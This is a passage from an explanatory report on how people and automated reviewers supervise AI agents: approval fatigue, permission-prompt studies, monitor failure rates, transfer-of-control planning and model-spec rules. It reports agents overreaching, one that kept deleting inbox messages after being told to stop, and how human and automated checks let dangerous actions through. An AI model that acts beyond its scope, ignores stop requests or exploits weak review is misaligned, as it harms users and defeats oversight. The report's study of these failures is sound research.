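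A less flattering explanation is that people get used to nothing going wrong and stop paying attention. The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence against this than it seems. People who have turned off permission prompts can no longer object by refusing one, so some of their objections will become interruptions even if they object no more often than before.

Longer turns also give people more to interrupt. Anthropic's later report *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. If turns of those lengths had the interruption rates from the February study, inexperienced users would interrupt once every 100 actions (5 ÷ 0.05) and experienced users once every 133 (12 ÷ 0.09). Experienced users could therefore interrupt more often per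 turn but less often per action. This is only an illustration, because the later report measured knowledge of the task and the February study measured time with the product.

The later report does offer some evidence that knowledgeable people supervise better. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 15% of experts' sessions and 4% of novices' still ended in a verified success. Novices also abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. However, the model that rated expertise based its ratings partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. People who steered a session well would therefore look more expert, so the link between expertise and recovery is somewhat circular. Knowing a subject well is also different from having experience with agents. An accountant using an agent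 for the first time may be better at spotting a wrong total than a programmer who has used one a thousand times.

The developers' survey is more concerning. Most respondents (57%) said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which fits the idea of a new strategy. But 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Those who gave agents more autonomy tended to do this more, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

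Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These habits were self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless action at a glance can be sensible. Doing the same when an agent wants to read passwords is harder to defend, which is one reason the researchers asked about each kind of action separately.

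Each of the two explanations may be right about a different kind of mistake. Developers most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. Part of that gap must come from risky commands being rarer. But a misunderstanding tends to become obvious as the work goes on, so someone watching can correct it in time, whereas a command that deletes the wrong folder may finish before anyone has read it. Experience could therefore make people much better at correcting an agent's misunderstandings but worse at preventing sudden damage.

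To find out, researchers would need to know how many wrong actions people let through, not just how often they interrupt. Suppose a new user's agent takes 10 wrong actions in a month and the user stops 5 of them. A year later, the same user gives the agent much more work and stops 9 of its 30 wrong actions in a month. The user now interrupts nearly twice as often but catches only 30% of the wrong actions, down from 50%. If the user had caught 20 of the 30, the optimistic explanation would be right. Researchers would also have to count harmful actions separately from mere detours, and follow the same people over time so that unhappy users leaving didn't distort the results.

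Researchers could plant harmless errors in an agent's work and record who stops them. They could also assign auto-approval at random to separate its effects from the habits of people who choose it. Wu and colleagues suggest measuring attention and the number of approval requests. If people who watch and interrupt look less closely at approval requests, they may have moved their attention elsewhere, but if everyone looks less closely as the requests accumulate, fatigue is a better explanation.

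Auto-approval has since become a less reliable sign of trust. When Anthropic collected its data, people had to choose to turn off the approval prompts. Now that auto mode is the default, a newcomer to Claude Code may see few prompts from the first session and may never have decided how far to trust the agent.

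## Do human approvals stop harmful actions?

A newcomer who starts in auto mode gets no chance to refuse most individual actions. How much protection they lose depends on how often people refuse harmful actions when asked to approve them. Anthropic published the largest set of figures on this in August 2026.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone can't show whether users make good decisions, because that depends on which commands deserved refusal. Users would approve 97% if 3% of commands deserved refusal and they refused exactly those. But if only one command in 1,000 deserved refusal, the same approval rate would mean they were refusing far too many.

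By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. They probably read plans more carefully, but plans also give them more to object to. A user may send back a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but they have little reason to reject a command that runs tests. Many users also avoid the prompts. About 62% have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

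### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

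The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If a tester had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) instead of 937 (89.0%). People refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so a person is a weaker backup than they would be if the two made errors independently.

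The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The drop is still consistent with people tiring of answering prompts.

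But fatigue can't be the main reason for the low score, because even the testers who saw the command early approved it 83% of the time. Some may have been used to clicking "yes" in their own work, and some may not have understood the command. Others may have understood it and not cared, since wiping a test environment wouldn't hurt them. This last possibility is the experiment's most serious weakness, because a lack of personal risk would lower the testers' score but not the model's.

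The test has other limits. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or how many auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. This matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Auto mode doesn't block everything: it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test on employees' agents, but those were different actions. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and has an interest in fewer interruptions. It says business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more code changes.

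There were enough testers that chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. Developers with their own files at risk would probably do better than the testers, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match auto mode. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, found Anthropic's case against constant approval convincing, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which doesn't depend on anybody noticing a bad command.

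### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026, where people did have something to lose. It had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured how severe the harm was. Overwriting a temporary file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

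Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rate for each mode, so we can't tell from them which mode leads to more harm overall. For example, if the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of 10,000 in auto mode, the published percentages would mean about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode.

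The users also chose their own modes. Someone may switch to manual approval because they are about to change a live database, and manual sessions would then look worse because the work was riskier. Some of the harmful actions may also never have triggered a prompt, because users' broad standing rules already allowed them. The comparison suggests that manual approval, as people use it, fails to stop a good deal of serious harm, but it is weaker evidence that auto mode caused the lower figure.

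### Approving, escalating or setting rules in advance

Most people who will use agents are not programmers and will never see a shell command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 Americans from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, including dealing with email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. Eleven actions were needed for what the user had asked, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with the trip's budget.

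Participants first said how they would want an assistant to handle eight example actions. They then supervised the day in one of three ways:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had an automated reviewer, which allowed some actions and referred the rest to them.
- 35 people set standing rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never".

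People with standing rules blocked only about 40% of the overreach, even though people can think about such rules calmly and the software applies them every time. People who approved each action blocked 59.6%, and those with the automated reviewer blocked 53.9%. After adjustment, the standing-rule group was 20.1 percentage points below the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points below the automated-reviewer group, but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

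The rules worked badly because most of them left the decision to the user. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The rules therefore sent 199 of this group's 245 overreach actions back to users, who approved 133 of them. The "allow" rules let through only another 15.

This group was also more permissive when a prompt appeared. The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when asked:

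| Overreach action | Approving every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
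| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of the difference could be selection. Someone who wants no agent to read their messages may have chosen "never" and so would not appear in the last column. But selection can't explain why this group blocked less overreach in total, because the total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. If the rules had only replaced refusals that people would have made later, the group would still have blocked about 60%. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but Yan's experiment can't show whether that is the reason.

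The clearest missed opportunity was in the rules about private information. Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without hindering the task. Only 10 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know what would come up, and "ask" must have seemed like the careful choice. Yan argues that "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes, so it isn't a neutral compromise. People in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

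Standing rules didn't clearly save time either. They reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but once Yan counted the time people spent writing the rules, the saving was about 13 seconds and could easily have been due to chance. Over a month, the time spent writing rules would matter less because people write them only once.

In real use, standing rules would also need software to recognise which rule applies. Yan built a classifier for this, in which a Claude model reads a tool's name, description and input format and labels what the tool can do. On 100 new tools, its labels exactly matched those of human judges 69% of the time, and it got the main action right 90% of the time. In a simulation with "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have covered and stopped 4% of those it should have left alone. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut the misses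 to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan had fixed the category of every action beforehand, so these errors didn't affect the participants, and the standing rules might have done even worse with a real classifier.

The study has some weaknesses. Yan, its only author, decided which actions counted as overreach, and some of those decisions are debatable. Nearly everybody was happy for the agent to call the airport, and some people may have wanted the insurance. The simulated day took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. Yan assigned people to the groups at random at first, but later recruited extra people only for the standing-rule group, which had ended up too small. That could have biased the comparison. The later recruits didn't create the result, though, because among the 94 people from the first round, the standing-rule group (only 16 people) did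 even worse, blocking 25.0 points less than those who approved everything.

### Why people did so much better in one study than another

In Anthropic's test, people stopped 13.6% of bad requests, while Yan's participants stopped 59.6% when each action needed their approval. The rate for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who judged requests with an ordinary short prompt, was between those two.

| Study | Bad requests | What people read | Bad requests stopped |
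|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in each session | A command | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | A short description | 45.0% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | A plain description with amounts and recipients | 59.6% |

People did worst with the most dangerous requests. A destructive command is easier to refuse than a $12 insurance policy only if the person reads and understands it. Anyone can see what "buy a $25 lounge pass" means, but even a programmer may need a moment to work out what a long command will delete.

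The share of bad requests probably matters as well. People soon learn to expect questionable requests when they make up more than a third of the total, but after 50 harmless prompts, people tend to assume the next is harmless too. Approving requests was also the whole task in Yan's study, whereas the prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers while they were trying to write code. The eight example questions had also just reminded Yan's participants that an assistant might do things they didn't want.

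The three experiments differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. Anthropic's set-up is closer to ordinary use for a programmer in the middle of a task, because harmful commands are rare and the prompts are technical. Yan's may be the better guide for someone whose assistant occasionally asks before buying something.

The automated reviewers also differed in what they could do. Auto mode can block an action outright, while the reviewer in Yan's study could only allow an action or refer it to the user. It referred all seven overreach actions and three of the 11 necessary ones. People then approved 46% of the overreach it referred. If it had blocked all ten actions instead, no overreach would have gone ahead, but three necessary steps would have needed the user's help.

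The two studies agree more than their headline figures suggest. In both, a model identified planted actions better than people did. They differ mainly in whether the model or the person made the final decision.

### Can too many approvals make an agent less safe?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability of agents. Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention as approval prompts pile up. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how this fatigue would affect safety.

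In the simulation, an agent proposes 125 actions, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. A "guard" made of fixed rules and a language model gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold means that the reviewer sees more actions. The reviewer's reliability depends on how many they have already seen:

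r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here the reliability r is the probability that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly, ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review, to 60% after 45 reviews and 20% after 65, and stays at 20% from then on.

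A dangerous action can get through if the guard lets it go ahead without review or if a tired reviewer approves it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second. For reviewers with a capacity of 25, the safest policy was to send 64% of actions for review, which let 42% of dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when they reviewed everything. For reviewers with a capacity of 50, the safest policy was to send 72%, which let 22% of dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when they reviewed everything.

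Turan assumed this fatigue and did not measure it. The formula makes reviewers get worse with every request past a certain point, so the simulation can't be evidence that real reviewers do. The simulated reviewers also never recover, whereas real people might after a break. Turan says that these are modelling results and that a study of real reviewers should come next.

The levels of danger are also unrealistic, because Turan chose the actions to be difficult and judged 83 of the 125 to need at least a person's approval. Others might have judged them differently. When three versions of a language model were told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about rules, their classifications of which actions were risky matched only moderately. The pragmatic version classified 87 of the actions as safe and the cautious one only 45.

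The simulation is more useful for showing that asking a reviewer less often makes an agent safer only if something else is good at choosing what to ask about. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous and spread evenly, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. Under Turan's formula, a reviewer who sees all 100 stops about 5.2 of the dangerous ones. If software picks out 30 actions that include eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stays fresh and stops about 7.9. But if the 30 include only five dangerous ones, the reviewer stops at most five, so asking about everything would have been better.

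How well reviewers perform when fresh also matters. Turan's reviewers start at 100%, while Anthropic's testers started at about 17%. If 17% is the best people can do with a certain kind of prompt, protecting their attention will achieve little.

### How attention comes and goes

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to real attention, although it studied finished work rather than permission prompts. In the study, 36 people used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the built-in checks fail, and in the last two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden fault. Participants had been told that the checks covered only the basics.

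People found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. Accepting code because it passes the tests seems to be common at work too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes developers who treat test results as a guarantee.

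An obvious failure made people more careful, but not for long. People fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues accounted for task difficulty. If this result holds up, a single success may be enough to make people relax again.

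Halfway through, participants saw the results of their first three tasks, and their success with hidden faults then rose from 28% to 51%. The feedback may have helped, though practice could also explain the improvement. Knowledge of Python helped, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

In interviews with 12 other people, several said they relaxed on purpose when a task was unimportant or the AI had been doing well. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise adjusted how closely they monitored agents based on risk and trust, but also on time and fatigue. People may find it hard to tell whether they are checking less because a task is harmless, which is good judgement, or because it is late in the day, which is not.

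### Can people still step in?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reasons for doubting that people can skip approving each step as long as they can take over when something goes wrong. It discusses industrial plants where automatic controllers had taken over normal operation, leaving operators to watch for faults.

Bainbridge points out that skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may have become an inexperienced one. But operators have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual. They also need to know what has been happening. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, while somebody responding to an alarm has to act on very little information.

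Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators write down the readings didn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check each decision as it happens, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

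Most of this applies to agents, with some differences. Someone supervising a programming agent can usually pause it and spend an hour reading the code, but a plant operator can't pause an overheating reactor. But the plant operators had once run their plants by hand. Bainbridge worried that the next generation would not have those skills, and a student who has always had an agent write their code or emails starts out without them.

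Later experiments tested the idea that more automation makes failures harder to handle. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while the system works, but worsens performance when the system fails, partly because people have lost track of the situation. The effect comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in which the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance (on a scale from −1 to 1) was 0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to take over.

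The damage seemed worst when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, though very few experiments tested this directly. Most agents are well past that point. For the student's email, the finding suggests that the student will understand the matter better if the agent only summarises the notes and leaves the student to decide what to ask.

However, most of the participants in those experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had expert operators do realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues reply that weaknesses in the simulation and its measures made it a poor test. Experts who know their system well may still be able to avoid the worst of the effect, but there is no reason here to expect the same of casual users.

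People who notice a problem can't always stop the agent. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. In 60 of the 695 incidents Wang and colleagues examined, the user could see the failure but had no real chance to prevent it. Among incidents with less autonomous agents, they found 42 failed attempts to intervene, 25 of which failed because the agent carried on, or did something worse, after the user objected. A stop button that works outside the model is therefore safer than a message asking the agent to stop.

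### Does supervision wear out the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues apply the strongest form of Bainbridge's argument to agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", since people who let agents do their work lose the skills and alertness they need to check it. They add that the agents may get worse too, because developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals could make agents' output more confident and easier to skim, and users would then check it even less.

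This is a position paper, and some of its claims are better supported than others. There is good evidence that people miss errors in automated work. The evidence that using AI makes people permanently worse at thinking is much more preliminary, and Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility they have not observed. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts and relies on the person to authorise its actions. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't rule out people learning to authorise actions well.

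The proposed remedies are worth considering even if the strongest claims turn out to be wrong. Some would change what happens when a reviewer makes a decision. For example, software could ask the reviewer what assumption an approval rests on. The question may be worthwhile before a large payment, but reviewers would soon start clicking through it if it appeared fifty times a day.

Employers could also change reviewers' working conditions by enforcing breaks, moving people between tasks, having them do some of the work without AI, and no longer rewarding them for the amount they approve. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator. Bainbridge also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Companies that buy agents to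 save money may resist that spending.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend measuring whether supervision works. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's work and see who catches them, as airports do with fake weapons in luggage scans. A reviewer who misses several might need a break or more training. This would show companies what share of bad actions their own reviewers stop, which is the number they most need and seldom have. But Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting errors may be compatible with that trust if reviewers know about the practice and find out afterwards which errors were planted. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also a kind of workplace surveillance, which managers could use against employees.

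### Fewer, better-chosen reviews

Several of these arguments support asking people to approve fewer, better-chosen actions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving experts' attention for decisions that need human judgement, and Turan's simulation supports the same policy.

Rough arithmetic shows why it is attractive to have an automated reviewer choose which actions a person checks. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous. A person who reviews them all will see one dangerous action in every 1,000. Suppose an automated reviewer flags 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones, rates taken from two of Anthropic's tests. It will flag about 9 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviews only those 49 will find a dangerous one in every five or six, which should make it much easier to stay alert.

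But the person shouldn't necessarily decide all 49. If people refuse 60% of the dangerous ones, as they did when asked to approve each action in Yan's study, they will stop about five of the original ten. Blocking all 49 automatically would stop about nine, but would also hold up 40 harmless actions. Adding a person therefore makes sense when it matters more to let harmless actions through, or when the person has information the software lacks, such as whether the user really meant to delete an old project.

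The evidence that fewer prompts make people more careful is also thin. People in Yan's study who saw 10 prompts instead of 18 blocked slightly less overreach, but this is a weak test because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, but they also have more reasons to. What people can do during a review may matter as much as how often they review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or return control to the user, who can then change the details of an action or add information before it runs. Someone who has to check a payment's amount and recipient to edit them is less likely to approve it without looking.

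Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, even though it has reported that people miss 86% of dangerous commands. A developer about to change a live database should be more careful than the testers were, although nobody has measured by how much. The developer knows what the database is for, has plenty to lose and may face such a decision once a week rather than fifty times an hour.

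A developer who follows the advice by switching to Manual mode loses the automated check, which did much better than human approval in Anthropic's test. It would probably be safer to leave auto mode on and add a standing rule that makes the agent ask before it touches the live system. Unlike the "ask" rules in Yan's study, this rule would cover only a few actions that the developer has good reason to read.

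## When should the agent itself stop and ask?

A rule that makes an agent ask before it touches a live database works because the developer knows in advance which action is dangerous, but often nobody knows that in advance. When the student asks for the notes from the last project meeting, the request seems clear until the agent finds two files in the folder, one from a full meeting on 12 March and one from a short call with half the group on 14 March. Only the agent then has reason to think the request is ambiguous. A permission prompt before the email goes out won't help unless it mentions the second file. A reviewer like the one in Claude Code's auto mode won't help either, because it can't see what the agent has read.

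The agent may also be the first to see that an action is riskier than it looked. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, describes an example from OpenAI's latest rules for its models. An agent pays a user's bills automatically, but asks first if the bank details on a bill have changed, because that could be a sign of fraud. A limit on payment size wouldn't catch this. A rule about bank details could, but nobody can write a rule for every odd thing that might turn up on a bill.

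However, an agent can only ask about a problem it has noticed. If it had opened the file from 12 March and stopped looking, it would have had no doubts and sent an incorrect email without asking. The student therefore can't rely on the agent's judgement alone.

### When nobody answers

Asking also takes time, and the person may not reply. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) studied this problem with Electric Elves, a group of software assistants that they and their colleagues used at the University of Southern California. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user for presentations. Friday often lacked information about where its user was or what the user wanted. The user could have supplied this, but would have found constant questions disruptive.

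Earlier systems mostly made a single choice between deciding alone and handing the decision to a person. Some, like Horvitz's, compared the expected benefits of each option, while others handed over the decision whenever the agent was uncertain, a mistake could do serious harm, or the agent lacked the ability to decide. Scerri and colleagues argue that either choice can go badly wrong when other people depend on the decision. If the agent hands over the decision and the user is out of reach, everybody else may be left waiting in a meeting room, and the agent may not know whether the user has read its question.

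The first version of Friday made scheduling errors. One user's agent cancelled a meeting with a director because it overgeneralised from a few examples of the user's decisions. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, without considering the nuisance to everyone else. A third volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, after he didn't answer in time.

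Scerri and colleagues' solution was to have the agent plan a sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. They use A for the agent trying to decide, H for handing the decision to a human, and D for changing the arrangements with other people to gain time. The strategy ADH works like this:

1. The agent tries to make the decision itself. If it succeeds, the strategy ends.
2. If it can't decide in time, perhaps because it is busy with more important work, it tells the others that the joint activity will start late. This inconveniences them but prevents a worse muddle.
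3. If it still can't decide, it hands the decision to the user and waits for an answer.

The steps can come in any order. Suppose a meeting starts in five minutes, the user is missing, and Friday has to decide whether the others should begin without them. The user would make a decision worth 10 points on average, and Friday would make one worth 6. There is a 50% chance that the user answers a message in any five-minute period. Once the meeting is due to start, every five minutes of waiting costs 5 points, but Friday can postpone the meeting by five minutes for 1 point. The options then have these values:

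| Strategy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once (A) | 6 | 6 |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes (H) | 10 − 5 | 5 |
| Ask, then decide after five minutes (HA) | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 | 8 |
| Ask, postpone after five minutes, then decide after five more (HDA) | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 1) | 8.5 |

Waiting indefinitely is the worst option, even though the user makes better decisions, because the others wait one extra period on average. Both mixed strategies do better than either simple choice. Postponing is worthwhile in this example as long as the penalty for it is less than 2 points.

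The example also shows how an agent could end up postponing a meeting 50 times. If every postponement subtracted only 1 point, the best policy would be to keep postponing until the user answered. But each postponement annoys people more than the last. If the second one subtracted 3 points, postponing again would be worth 5 points (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 3), so Friday should make its own decision, which is worth 6.

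Friday chose its strategies with a Markov decision process, a method for finding the best sequence of actions when the results are uncertain. Scerri and colleagues report that it ran around the clock for several months and made many thousands of decisions about when to hand over control, and that it decided sensibly. It often transferred control several times for a single decision because a user hadn't responded.

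Acting when no answer comes is reasonable for a meeting, but not for deleting files. Suppose a mistake would be so harmful that Friday's own decision would be worth −20 points on average. Asking, then deciding after five minutes without an answer, would be worth −5 points, while waiting indefinitely would still be worth 5. Often an agent can do something better than either deciding alone or waiting. If it gets no answer about an email, it can save the email as a draft and continue with other work, so the student loses some time but nobody receives the wrong message.

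### What developers ask of their models

Friday's designers calculated when it should ask. Developers of today's agents instead train models to follow written principles, which some developers publish. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the company's rules for its models as of October 2025, including detailed ones for agents. OpenAI accepted that confirming every step would often be impractical, so it wanted the model and the user to share a clear "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which parts of a job the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change along the way, and when it must pause.

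In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to book everything for a business trip to London. Before it starts, the model lists what it plans to book, proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and states its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights. The user can correct all of this in one reply, which would make many later permission prompts unnecessary. OpenAI considered this important because frequent requests over trivial actions could teach people to confirm everything automatically.

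Once the user had agreed to a scope, the agent had to stay within it, even if going beyond it seemed in the user's interest. If it couldn't finish the job that way, it had to explain the problem and ask for a wider scope. Every scope also needed a time limit, after which the agent would stop until the user agreed to a new one. The time limit would help somebody who starts an agent on Friday afternoon and forgets about it.

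OpenAI also wanted models to limit their side effects, especially irreversible ones. For example, if a user asked for a tidier inbox, the model should offer to show the user a list before unsubscribing from any newsletters, and to archive old promotions instead of deleting them. Archived messages are easy to restore, so the user doesn't need to check each one. Where an irreversible step is necessary, the recommended precautions include making a backup, doing a trial run, and recording what the agent did and how to reverse it.

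OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to what people intend and open to their oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the revision with the previous version and found them similar in practice, with a few changes that matter for agents.

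One change made controlling side effects a "user-level" principle, which users can explicitly override, instead of a "root-level" one, which they couldn't. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but notes that a Claude model thought it made no practical difference, given what users could already permit. That seems plausible when a user tells an agent to delete their own old files without a backup. It is less reassuring when somebody else would bear the loss, because the user can then waive a precaution that protects that person.

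Other changes are stricter. Models shouldn't get around a restriction by having another agent do what is forbidden. They should make their actions easy to follow, report signs that oversight has failed, and support people's attempts to correct them or shut them down. According to KIberblick, the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. It also shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference. A student who once let the agent send a message unchecked hasn't agreed to that for every later message.

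The new version also has advice on what to do when the model suspects that the user is making a mistake. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it and ask whether to go ahead, but the user decides. The model shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually choose as a choice the user has already made, so it shouldn't send a politer email on the user's behalf or hold the original back without telling them.

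Anthropic has a comparable document called Claude's constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic treats the time lost waiting for a person as a real problem on long tasks. It wants Claude to reduce these delays by, for example, finding a way to ask someone a question while continuing with other work, or making choices that are clear and reversible. Claude should be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. It should preferably raise doubts before starting a task, since abandoning it halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. It should also be honest about what it did and didn't do.

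OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree about irreversible actions and honest reporting. They differ more over how an agent should know what it may do without asking. OpenAI's 2025 rules forbade the agent to go beyond an explicit agreement, while Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement about when asking is worth the delay. Mowshowitz says OpenAI emphasises principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the difference has grown. But OpenAI's new emphasis on judgement suggests that the difference is still one of degree.

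An explicit scope lets people check whether the agent kept to it. Anyone can see that a $4,300 hotel bill exceeds a $4,000 budget, but it is harder to say whether an agent should have asked about a particular hotel. Judgement works better in situations that nobody thought to include in the scope, such as the changed bank details.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but a published rule that an agent should ask doesn't guarantee that it will. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick reports. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with an earlier version, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those models are no longer its newest. The scores also cover the whole document, so they don't show how often an agent pauses when it should.

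### Do agents ask at the right moments?

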